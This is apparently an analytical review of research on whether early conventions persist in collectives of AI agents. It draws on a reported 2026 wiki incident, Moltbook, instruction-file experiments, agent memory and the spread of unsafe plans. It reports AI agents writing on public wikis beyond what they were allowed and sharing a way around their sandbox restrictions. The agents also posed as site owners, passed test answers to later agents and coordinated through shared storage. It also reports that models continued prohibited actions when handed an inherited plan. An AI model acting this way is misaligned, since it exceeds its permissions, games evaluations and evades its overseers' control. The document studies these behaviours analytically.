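Replacing the model might not remove a founding feature. De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their models leaned in the same direction on most topics, probably because their training was similar. If a developer switched every agent to another company's model and the population kept its opinion, the shared record might have preserved it, or the new model might have preferred that opinion from the start. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would also have to start the new model without the old record and see which opinion it reached.

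## Records of AI agents outside the laboratory

In May and June 2026, thousands of AI agents left notes for one another on a few small public wikis, websites whose pages any visitor can edit. No researcher had set this up or chosen what the agents could read. Most of the agents lasted only an hour or two, but the wikis stored every edit, so we can see what was on a page when each newcomer wrote on it and what later agents adopted from earlier ones.

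### Notes for the next agent

The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking timed tests. Each had to find a number on a public statistics website, wait ten to ninety minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. OpenAI intended them to read the web but not to write on it. However, the agents discovered that they could edit some old wikis just by requesting a web address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that using such requests only for reading is a convention that some wiki software does not enforce.

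Mowshowitz dates the first probe of a wiki to 11 May and the first successful edit to 24 May. Most of the edits went to DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. An agent that had reached the fourth question of the test would record the earlier questions and its answers so that an agent still on the second could prepare. Agents also shared a way around the restrictions on their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, and some posed as the site's owners.

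A volunteer moderator discovered the posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them by hand (Murtuza, 2026, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*). Activity peaked between 16 and 22 June and then died out. OpenAI may have ended the activity, since visitors from its network addresses appeared on the wiki on 21 and 22 June.

Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the record on 4 September. They had linked the agents to OpenAI through usernames such as OpenAIResearcher and network addresses. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, SiliconANGLE reported. This evidence was circumstantial, since anyone can choose a username or rent a cloud computer, but OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges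 ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

Other agents have turned shared storage into a message board. In July, OpenAI agents did this with a cache of software packages while attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that such communication usually began with an agent using storage as its own external memory. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes laboratory agents that coordinated through a shared store without being told it was shared.

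### A new population every few hours

The published record contains 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses it to study how newcomers chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their notes. The paper concentrates on the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit to a page about the test questions. These usernames account for 5,929 edits, nearly all made between 16 and 22 June.

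This left out many agents doing other things, including 753 usernames that appeared on 18 June, when a swarm of agents spent the evening storing links to a government data set. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with all 3,099 usernames that the record did not mark as human.

Half of the usernames with at least two edits were active for two hours or less, so the wiki could replace its whole population several times in a day. That would take a company decades. Pages lasted much longer. Half of those the moderator deleted had stayed up for about fifteen days or more, so a newcomer could read notes from agents that had been gone for a week.

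But newcomers mostly read what was recent. The wiki had no index, only a feed of the latest edits. In 89% of cases where an agent added to a page for the first time, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed. A page that filled a fifth of those lines attracted about a fifth of the choices. Among equally visible pages, one with fifty earlier authors was hardly more likely to be chosen than one with a few. An early page therefore gained no lasting advantage from having been popular.

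The agents' usernames followed fashions. Agents built them from capitalized pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08, and the 1,201 usernames contained only 256 different pieces. If 20% of the last thirty names included "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. The thirty names before those had much less influence. About two of the five most common pieces changed each day. "Watcher" was popular on 17 June, "Feb" the next day, and "Scout" and "OECD" by 20 June.

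### The copying rule

The wording of the notes changed less uniformly, because each page tended to keep its own conventions. De Marzo and colleagues followed 17 pairs of competing forms. Two pairs were names the agents had coined on the wiki, such as R4 and #4 for the fourth round of a test. Seven were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", and eight were writing habits, such as whether to put a comma in 1,234.

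If A and B are the two forms, De Marzo and colleagues describe the probability that an agent writes A as

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page. μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A even when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. The researchers interpret these two numbers, which they call floors, as the agent's own default. For example, agents that saw only #4 on a page still wrote R4 about 5% of the time, while agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14% of the time.

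In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page had one form, while most of the last thirty uses across the wiki had the other. The newcomer followed the page in 72% of these cases. As a result, two uses on the same page matched 19 percentage points more often than two uses on different pages. A simulation based on the rule gave a gap of 15 points.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the first writer sets the convention for all later ones. They also write that no amount of copying could move the agents from their default where the floor is large. Both claims are stronger than the rule implies. Even with capital letters, where the default was fairly strong, about 86% of agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote it that way. A weak but nonzero default will also gradually reduce the first writer's influence, at a rate we can calculate.

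### How an early lead fades

Suppose that a page is permanent and that every newcomer can see everything on it. Let μ = μ_A + μ_B, the agents' summed tendency to write their own default. There is one share of A at which the chance of writing A equals the share already on the page, which is ρ* = μ_A/μ. If A starts above that level, we can call the difference its lead:

x = ρ − ρ*

According to the copying rule, the next use has an expected lead of (1 − μ)x. On a page with n uses, adding one more gives an average lead of

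[nx + (1 − μ)x] / (n + 1) = [1 − μ/(n + 1)]x

Multiplying these factors from an early point with n₀ uses up to n uses gives a remaining lead of roughly (n/n₀)^(−μ).

The table applies this to the average values of μ that De Marzo and colleagues found, starting from a page's third use. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

| Kind of convention | μ | Lead left after 300 uses | Uses before half the lead is gone |
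|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 0.09 | 67% | About 7,700 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.23 | 36% | About 70 |
| Habits of writing | 0.28 | 28% | About 40 |

If the first three uses on a page all have the same form, and the agents' defaults favour neither form, then after 300 uses the initial form's expected share falls from 100% to 83% for a coined name and to 64% for a writing habit. These are averages over many pages, and a single page could differ greatly from them by chance.

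The lead fades more slowly as the page grows, because each new use is a smaller part of what the next agent sees. In the earlier calculation for a company, members who left took the trait with them, so the excess halved at regular intervals. On the wiki, an agent's notes still count fully after it leaves. The lead still approaches zero, because agents copy each option in proportion to how often they see it. The effect could be permanent only if agents copied the majority more than proportionally, as in the conformity equation.

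A rolling feed loses the founders' influence much faster than a permanent page does. Suppose that 30 uses all have the early form and agents then add 300 more. With μ = 0.09, a permanent page would keep about 81% of the early form's lead, while a feed showing only the last 30 uses would keep about 17%. With μ = 0.28, the page would keep about half and the feed less than 1%. After 30 new uses, the feed no longer contains the founders' own words, only copies and copies of copies. The names in the feed influenced newcomers' choice of name, although the names of a page's earlier authors predicted it better. The faster loss in the feed may therefore be part of the reason why fashions in names could change in a day while pages kept their conventions.

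However, almost no real page approached 300 uses. The 679 pages about test questions received 5.6 edits on average, and only about five of them had 40 or more usernames. Half of the pages with at least two edits received their last one within about an hour of the first. Under the rule, a coined name would lose only 5% of its lead between the third and sixth uses, and a writing habit would lose 16%. A typical page was therefore consistent partly because agents stopped writing on it before its first form could fade.

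Murtuza's analysis of the same record found that activity on pages fell sharply after the moderator deleted them. This is weak evidence that deletion discouraged the agents, because pages were short-lived and most had probably been silent for days by the time the moderator reached them.

### Other explanations for the matching forms

Agents on the same page might use the same forms because they had the same task. For example, agents taking figures from one statistics website might all write 1,234 with a comma because the website does, and an agent with a question about OECD data might put "OECD" in its username without having seen another agent do so. The pages were grouped by the source of the question, so it is hard to separate a page's influence from the task's.

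Changes in individual agents' wording are some of the best evidence for copying. A shared task is less likely to explain them, because an agent usually kept the same task throughout its run. When an agent, identified by username, had previously used one of two near-synonyms and most uses on the page were of the other, it switched to the page's form 77% of the time. For coined names and writing habits, it switched about half the time.

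The simulations provide mixed support for copying. For page choice, the researchers used the observed rate at which agents created new pages, and the simulation correctly predicted how rarely a page attracted many usernames. For names, they chose the innovation rate that best matched both the number of different name pieces and the count of the most common one. The match on those two figures is therefore not further evidence of copying.

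Usernames also don't reliably show which agent wrote what, since one agent could change its name and several could use the same one. Counting a renamed agent as a newcomer could weaken or strengthen the apparent copying, although De Marzo and colleagues argue that it can only weaken it. If an agent writes R4 on a page, changes its name and writes R4 there again, the record shows a newcomer matching the page, when the agent has only repeated itself.

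Murtuza's results give this worry some empirical support. His first analysis seemed to show strong coordination between agents, but he had selected only pairs of edits by different usernames before testing how often the usernames differed. After he corrected this, edits close together on the same page came from a single username more often than expected by chance. This is compatible with copying, because an agent can copy a week-old note. But if the same agents often wrote several times in succession, any name change between edits would make an existing agent look like a newcomer.

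The record also doesn't show what any agent read. De Marzo and colleagues reconstructed the page and the feed as they were before each edit, but an agent may have looked at only part of either or read other pages without writing on them. Agents also wrote on other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers claim to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, although much of it lacks independent confirmation.

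The most serious gap is that the model itself may have changed. De Marzo and colleagues say that anything passed from one group of agents to the next must have gone through the pages. That holds if the tests were evaluations, which leave a model's weights unchanged, but Murtuza notes that the investigators who released the record were unsure whether the tests were part of training or evaluation. Training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. If the tests were part of training and agents that used the wiki got better scores, later agents might have started out inclined to look for one. This could partly explain why the whole practice lasted for weeks, but not why two pages differed on the same afternoon.

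A prefix that appeared in both the wiki and the Hugging Face attack raises the same problem. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that agents on the wiki gave backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ" when the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order. In July, agents in the package cache began their messages with "zz" because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top. Mowshowitz thinks the later prefix came from the wiki.

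Without evidence of a route from the wiki to the later agents, the simpler explanation is that they invented the prefix separately. Anyone working with an alphabetical list might think of the letter z. *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the investigators thought different models had run the two groups. *The Crowd in the Machine* notes that agents in the July incident also sometimes invented the same convention independently. If the later agents did inherit the prefix, it would be a feature that survived by acquiring a new function, as unsigned articles did at The Economist.

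### Was a page's convention an imprint?

A wiki page has something like a sensitive period, because its first few uses make up most of what the next agent sees, while the three-hundredth makes almost no difference. Its later conventions also reflect the choices of early agents that have since gone. This satisfies two parts of Marquis and Tilcsik's definition of imprinting.

The third part requires the convention to persist after conditions change, and the evidence for this is weak. The task, and presumably the model and its instructions, changed little during the life of a typical page. Each new agent could also still read the original text. An agent that copies R4 from the page is responding to a present cause, even if the agent that put it there no longer exists.

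Murtuza found 62 edits in which agents recreated a page that the moderator had deleted. If recreated pages returned to their old convention more often than new pages on the same task adopted it, the convention would have survived the deletion of the page that recorded it. A researcher would still have to check that the agents had not copied it from the feed or from another page.

The agents' defaults came from their model or prompt, so a habit such as capitalizing CONFIRMED could last after every member had been replaced, even if new agents did not pick it up from earlier ones. This explanation is much weaker for coined names, which the model would rarely produce unless it had seen them. Coined names are therefore the best candidates for an imprint, but they also depended most on agents being able to see the page.

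### Moltbook's unchanging agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in forums on topics such as philosophy or cryptocurrency. Unlike the agents on the wiki, many kept returning for weeks, so researchers could check whether belonging to a community changed them.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little socialization among the agents on the site it studied. Agents barely adjusted what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with. The average content of the site settled quickly, but individual posts remained very different from one another. No stable group of leaders formed, and the agents did not agree on which accounts were influential. Li, Li and Zhou suggest that each agent's direction came from its model or first prompt.

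The stable average is weak evidence of a culture. If thousands of agents each followed their own fixed instructions, their average would hardly change from day to day, even if none of them read what the others wrote. It is more informative that no account kept a leading position on the site, because a founder's influence could then hardly have lasted through personal standing.

Even so, distinct communities developed. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents in 42 forums over 18 weeks. The difference between the forums' vocabularies grew by about a third. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 of the forums and significantly less alike within 8. Smaller, more specialized forums tended to become uniform faster.

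To find out why, the researchers looked separately at agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not grow more alike, even in forums where posts overall did. However, newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined. These posts scored 0.47 for similarity in meaning to the chosen forum and 0.34 to another forum picked at random, where 1 is the highest possible score. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities became distinct through sorting, by attracting and keeping suitable agents.

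Much of this fit may come from topic, since an agent that chooses a forum about cryptocurrency will probably post about cryptocurrency. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the posts with the agents' public descriptions. The descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted, but a one-line description may omit most of an agent's system prompt, and the data do not include the prompts.

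On the wiki, agents copied the form on a page the first time they wrote on it. Newcomers to Moltbook may do the same. An agent that reads several posts before writing its first could adapt to the forum within seconds and appear to have arrived compatible, and its later posts would show no further change. The data are therefore good evidence against slow adaptation but cannot rule out immediate copying. An experimenter could distinguish immediate copying from prior compatibility by assigning identical agents to forums at random.

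### Instructions that never stop

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, looked in the software for the source of the agents' behaviour. Most Moltbook agents run on a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each time an agent writes, the scaffold assembles its system prompt, descriptions of its tools, files about its identity and memory, and instructions for using Moltbook. For one representative agent, these came to about 25,300 tokens, the words and pieces of words a model reads. The post the agent was answering might add 200, or less than 1% of the total.

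The identity files give the agent a name and a character, with directions such as "Have opinions". The scaffold also fetches the Moltbook instructions every thirty minutes to four hours, including directions to upvote generously and to put engaging with others ahead of creating posts. An agent that behaves in May as it did in February may therefore be following the same text, which it has received hundreds of times since. Its behavior would then persist because the original cause still operates, which is the rival explanation to imprinting.

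The amount of text is a poor measure of its influence. About 8,000 of the 25,300 tokens describe tools, and a short post can still determine what a reply is about. More importantly, Dube and colleagues found no automatic way for an agent to keep what it reads. OpenClaw agents have memory files, but a post enters them only if the agent writes it there. Otherwise the post is gone at the next session, while the identity file is loaded again. This could explain why an agent might respond to a forum immediately but not change gradually over many weeks.

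Testing whether a forum had an imprint would require the owners of its agents to replace the agents' identity files and leave the old posts in place. If the forum's style changed at once, it had depended on the files. If agents with new files kept the style, they would have to be getting it from the old posts. Moltbook could run a similar test by changing the instructions it sends to every agent.

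People may also have been more involved than the data show. Li, Li and Zhou describe Moltbook as having no human users, but people configure the agents and can change their instructions at any time. The archive records which account made each post, but not whether a person had just told the agent what to write. The wiki's record, by comparison, marks three accounts as human, and the moderator's deletions there prompted at least one new convention.

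In the 23 days of Moltbook activity that Dube and colleagues studied, the busiest 1% of agents, about 470 accounts, produced 76% of all posts and comments. A forum could keep a recognizable style for months because a few owners kept running the same busy agents there, much as a young company keeps its founder's habits while the founder is still in charge.

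## Correcting an AI collective after it has started

Replacing the members of an AI collective may do little to end an early habit, because new sessions of the same model have the same weights and usually read the same prompt and files. A developer who wants to end the habit has to find out what preserves it. The main places to look are the model's weights, the standing instructions, the scaffold, the shared record, and the measures that people or programs use to judge the work.

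### Model weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further. Most companies only rent a model, so their main option is to switch to a different one. Switching changes every agent at once but leaves the prompts, scaffold and records in place, much as if a firm replaced all its staff overnight but kept its handbook and files.

Retraining is less predictable than switching. A developer can't delete a habit from a model's weights the way they can delete a line from a file, and training that weakens the habit in some situations may leave it intact in others.

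Habits in the model's weights formed before the collective existed, like the routines that lawyers bring from an earlier firm. They are therefore not imprints of the collective's founding, and every group that runs on the same model has them. But if a developer trains the model on the collective's own work, early habits could pass into the weights and survive even if someone deleted every prompt and record.

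### System prompts and instruction files

A coding agent, which writes and edits software, usually gets standing instructions from two sources. The company that makes the agent writes the system prompt and tool descriptions, which most users never see. The people who run a software project can add a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of each session. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent can write the first version of this file, so a project's founding text may partly reflect the model's tendencies.

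These texts resemble the statutes at Zeiss, except that agents read them anew in every session, with no memory of earlier versions. A revision therefore meets no resistance from agents attached to the old text, but the work they did under it remains.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied how the makers of five coding agents revise the instructions and tool descriptions they give the model. They captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases sent to its model. Only 29% of new releases changed this text, and half of each agent's editing came in 5 to 10 releases.

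Some lines lasted much longer than others. Nearly every release of Anthropic's Claude Code included a line instructing the model to credit itself as co-author of its changes, while the policy on writing comments in code changed five times. The two were equally easy to edit. The co-author line probably lasted because Anthropic still wanted it, in which case it is a standing instruction rather than an imprint. OpenCode, another of the five agents, had a similar line and dropped it in August 2025.

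OpenCode also provides some evidence that founding text can be replaced quickly. In June 2025, 87% of the segments in its instructions matched Claude Code's. Later that year, up to 90% matched those of OpenAI's Codex, so OpenCode had replaced nearly all its original wording. A firm that changed its handbook that completely within months could hardly expect its staff to follow the new one.

Makers often give little explanation for these changes. Paixão and colleagues traced revisions to the instructions of the four agents whose code is public and found that only 48% came with a direct reason. A later maintainer may keep an old line because nobody knows whether it still matters.

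Projects seem to neglect their own files more, although estimates vary widely. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 files and found that 33% to 41%, depending on the coding agent, had never changed since they were first saved. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports 58%, but two-thirds of its files were less than six months old. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites 74% for company projects. The lowest estimate comes from projects where coding agents were already contributing, so people had more reason to maintain the file.

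Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 revisions and found that 66 added instructions, 32 reworded them, and at most 19 deleted any. Early instructions therefore tend to stay while new ones are added around them.

People also tend to revise a file when something draws their attention to it. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), 65% of changes to CLAUDE.md files accompanied other changes to the project, and 48% of changes to the files for GitHub Copilot seemed to respond to problems such as agents' errors. An outdated line that causes no visible failure is likely to go unnoticed.

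### Leaving, deleting or correcting an old line

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested the effect of such lines. They found three real projects in which someone had moved part of the code but left the old location in the instruction file. People had since edited these files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting the location. The researchers asked two Claude models to fix bugs in these projects, with the old line left in place, deleted or corrected. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

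| What the old line described | Left in place | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Where to find a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The second line had no effect because none of the bugs required the code it described. In the other two cases, corrections took full effect immediately, but deletions did not always work. When the bug report was vague, half the agents in the procedure case still looked in the old folder, even though no file mentioned it anymore.

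Every run was a new session, and none of these agents had ever read the old line. They guessed the folder from the structure of the code. Either its name was an obvious guess, or the rest of the code still reflected the old layout. Only the second would be a trace of the project's past, but an observer might take either for an imprint that had outlived its source.

Deleting the test command also didn't reduce the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about 7.8 tool calls per task when the command was wrong or missing and 5.8 when it was right. The researchers could not detect a similar increase for the other model because its runs varied too much.

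Nearly every agent fixed its bug whatever the file contained, so a maintainer who looked only at results would have had no reason to suspect the file. Agents used an old location in 133 runs, but mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the final replies from those runs. No agent suggested correcting the file, and none changed it in any of the 732 runs. They hadn't been asked to, but this helps explain how an outdated line can last through many changes of agent, with each one working around the problem and leaving it for the next.

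The researchers chose three lines that had already survived several edits, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such lines are. They cite a survey in which an automatic checker flagged possibly outdated references in 23% of 356 projects. Some errors last only briefly. Xu and Wu describe a file in a large project that was wrong for 13 days before its maintainers corrected it.

An old instruction can also undo a change that people have already made. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as how to report messages, while all the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added features, they followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's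 original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the way models rank what they read. Developers train models to put users' instructions above text that a tool returns, so that a malicious web page cannot redirect them. An agent receives an instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. They therefore added one sentence to the user's own instructions, giving existing code precedence over the documentation where the two conflicted. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, and no agent rewrote existing code.

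This is good evidence that one standing instruction can override another immediately. It is weaker evidence that agents stick to old conventions, because in the set-up as described, they were not told that the file was older than the code. If a team had just decided to change its convention, its new file would conflict with its old code in the same way, and the added sentence would make agents keep the founders' convention and ignore the correction.

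### Scaffold code and roles

A scaffold's maintainers decide which tools the agents have, what order the agents work in and what role each agent plays. A new version takes effect when the agents restart. Paixão and colleagues report that one release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for finding other tools on demand, and that the next release restored them a day later. Agents that start afresh have no old routines to give up, so they largely avoid the risky transition in Hannan and Freeman's theory.

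Changing one practice can break others that depend on it. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, writing a report in a fixed format that a program then reads. If the developer changes only the format, the reviewer's prompt and the program will both be wrong. A developer can change all the parts of a software system at once more easily than a firm can change its complementary practices, but the developer still has to know which parts depend on one another. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' three projects, someone had moved the code without noticing that the instruction file depended on its location.

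A role in a scaffold is also a little like a position imprint, but it persists through a written description rather than through colleagues' expectations. If the developer deletes the role, the other agents won't expect anyone to fill it, unless the shared record still contains messages addressed to, for example, "the reviewer".

In *Open Problems in DAOs*, Tan, Merk and colleagues (2024) suggest studying how imprinting happens in groups that use programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to enforce rules among their members. They present no data on it. They also point out that these groups can fork, meaning that one group splits off from another and keeps exactly the same history. Two forks that later had different rules would provide an unusually good comparison, although people would choose which fork to join.

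### Shared records

Agents can often add to a shared record, so it grows as they do their ordinary work. Dube and colleagues think Moltbook can change this way, as agents answer and reuse one another's posts. Whoever controls the record can delete an entry, but by then agents may have acted on it and written new entries of their own.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the effect of single memory entries. The researchers chose cases in which an agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. When the lesson stayed in memory, agents repeated its error in 50% of runs. Deleting the lesson reduced this to 30%, and correcting it reduced it further. The lesson may not have caused the errors that remained after deletion, since the model might make the same mistake without it. Measuring how often that happens would require agents that had never had the lesson or any record made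 under its influence.

Erasing a record entirely can create new errors. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports an experiment that withheld every fact agents needed for a task. Claude Opus reported the missing file in all eight trials. The smaller Claude Haiku reported it in one of eight and invented a replacement in three. If a collective's record were erased and an invented file entered the new one, that file would become a founding condition that nobody had chosen.

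Deleting an entry can also fail because the records it influenced remain. Suppose an agent clears a cache, passes a test by luck and stores the rule "always clear the cache first". Forty later agents follow the rule, and the record fills with successful runs that begin by clearing the cache. If someone then deletes the rule, the next agent that looks for lessons in those runs may well write it again.

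Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). It resembles what happens when a firm removes a rule from its handbook but new recruits still learn it by watching their colleagues. It is the mechanism in this section closest to a tradition that persists without its original instruction.

Direct evidence for error reproduction is still limited. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier stored rules and later ones, which could reflect reproduced errors or the same model drawing the same conclusions twice. They also tested agents using three models on three sets of tasks. In seven of the nine comparisons, agents that used both past runs and stored rules did worse than agents that used only past runs, though some of the gaps were small. The rules may have contained errors, or they may have taken up space that past runs would otherwise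 have filled.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records of past runs but discarding, after each task, any advice drawn from them. This design had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons, including those with other published methods. Part of its advantage may come from choosing a suitable kind of advice for each task, so the success rates do not show how much it prevented errors from being reproduced. The design also does not fully remove the problem, because bad advice can still shape a run whose record later agents study.

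### Inheriting unfinished work

An agent may inherit a plan that a predecessor has already begun. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare the spread of an unsafe plan to an infection. They built 20 simulated tasks, each with a prohibited action. Four models took that action in 0 to 5% of runs on normal tasks. When the models received a history in which a predecessor was about to take it, followed only by the word "Continue", they took it in 40 to 95% of runs. Every model also took the action more often after such a history than when the researchers openly asked for it, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

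In Wu and colleagues' mathematical model, an unsafe strategy can keep spreading if each affected agent passes it, on average, to more than one other agent that adopts it. Suppose an affected agent hands work to four others before someone stops it, and 40% of them adopt the strategy. Each case then causes 1.6 new ones, so the number grows. If someone stops each agent twice as fast, it reaches only two others and causes 0.8 new cases, so the spread dies out. Stopping affected agents sooner can therefore end the spread even if it doesn't make other agents more resistant.

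The experiment tested only one step of such a chain. The researchers produced the unsafe histories with a model they call "cracked", which refused less than usual, and gave those histories directly to the agents. Histories from real collectives might have less influence. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so a rate of 0% means none in 20 runs.

The study also did not measure how often agents recover. When the researchers supplied only part of the history, one model took no prohibited actions in 60 runs, but it completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. An agent can avoid causing harm by ceasing to act, without returning to its proper work.

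The results also bear on long conversations, because a model rereads the earlier part of a conversation each time it answers. A wrong assumption near the beginning is therefore still present at the end, like an old line in an instruction file. The results don't show whether a later correction would override it. The agents were told to "Continue", which gave them no reason to reconsider, so they may have followed the early plan only because nobody had corrected it. Wu and colleagues propose repeating the test with an explicit order against the inherited plan.

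### The measures of good work

The operator can usually make immediate changes to the tests, ratings or rewards that determine which results count as good, but work that passed under the old measures remains in the record. If the developer also used those measures in training, their effects remain in the weights. Similarly, when a firm changes its promotion criteria, the people promoted under the old ones continue to shape it.

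Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, show how much these criteria can matter. They studied one agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned the path of a car and one that identified attacks on a network. Each agent kept a memory of past tasks and tended to repeat what it had done on similar ones. The researchers gave every version of an agent the same starting memory and varied only what it could add. The table shows success rates.

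| What the agent could add | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every result | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Results checked against the known answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The agents ended far apart on the first two tasks even though their founding memories were identical. Someone who saw only the final agents might attribute the difference to how they began, but it came from a rule that had applied throughout. Most of the results come from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in newer models.

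A measure can also hide the need for correction. When the test command in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study was out of date, 19 of Claude Sonnet's 40 runs first checked the repair with a command that ran no tests, and the software reported no error. A collective that stored every apparently successful check would have kept these runs as good examples.

### A test with two kinds of collective

An experimenter could tell an imprint from a standing instruction by starting two groups of collectives with the same model, scaffold and tasks. In one group, the founding prompt requires a second agent to review every change. In the other, it tells agents to make changes on their own. Once each collective has built up a shared record, the experimenter gives them all the same new prompt and replaces every agent with a fresh session. The experimenter keeps the record in half of each group and erases it in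 the other half, then counts how often the new agents ask for a review.

The new prompt should neither require nor forbid reviews. If it required them, nearly all the agents might comply, which would hide any remaining habit of reviewing. A second version of the experiment could forbid reviews, to test whether the habit continues despite the ban or appears only when the instructions leave the choice to the agents.

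| Difference with the record kept? | Difference with the record erased? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The founding prompt was only a standing instruction |
| Yes | No | The record preserves the difference |
| Yes | Yes | Something outside the record preserves it |
| No | Yes | Chance, or an outside influence that the record offsets |

Once the record is erased, the two groups have the same model, prompt and scaffold, so their behavior should differ only by chance. A larger difference would mean the experimenter missed something, such as a test the agents changed, files they left in a cache, or contact with another run. Wu and colleagues found that some supposedly separate runs in a public testing tool could exchange information over a shared network. A difference would also remain if someone had trained each group's model on that group's work.

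Even if the difference between groups depends on the record, it could come from a copy of the founding prompt in an early agent's notes. The experimenter would need a third treatment that removes the prompt and every restatement of it but keeps the code, decisions and ordinary messages. If the groups still differ, the new agents must be learning the practice from what earlier agents did.

Even then, every newcomer would be reading the founders' own work. To test whether the collective renews the practice itself, the experimenter could gradually hide the oldest entries until agents saw only what the founders' successors had written. The collective would then resemble the dark-room groups after the last confederate had left. If the difference continued through several complete replacements, that would be strong evidence of an imprint. If it faded, the experimenter could still measure its half-life.

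Comparing both groups with collectives that begin with the new prompt would show whether the two founding prompts had the same lasting effect, which comparing the groups only with each other would not reveal. Other collectives could receive the review instruction for an equally long period midway through their runs. If its lasting effect were just as large, the result would show hysteresis but not that founding is a sensitive period.

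The experiment would need many collectives, because agents that share a record influence one another and fifty of them in one collective count as a single case. If the share of changes sent for review typically varies by 15 percentage points between collectives with the same founding prompt, about 10 collectives per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 36 per group.

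Researchers have run parts of this test. Mehtiyev and colleagues kept, deleted or corrected a founding instruction and used new agents each time, but each agent worked alone. *Beyond Self-Reflection* did much the same with a stored lesson. Gupta and colleagues gave groups of agents different initial norms, and Muralidharan and colleagues replaced a third of a group's members. None of these studies combined giving differently founded collectives the same new prompt, replacing every agent and varying whether the record survived. There may be no published study that does all three.
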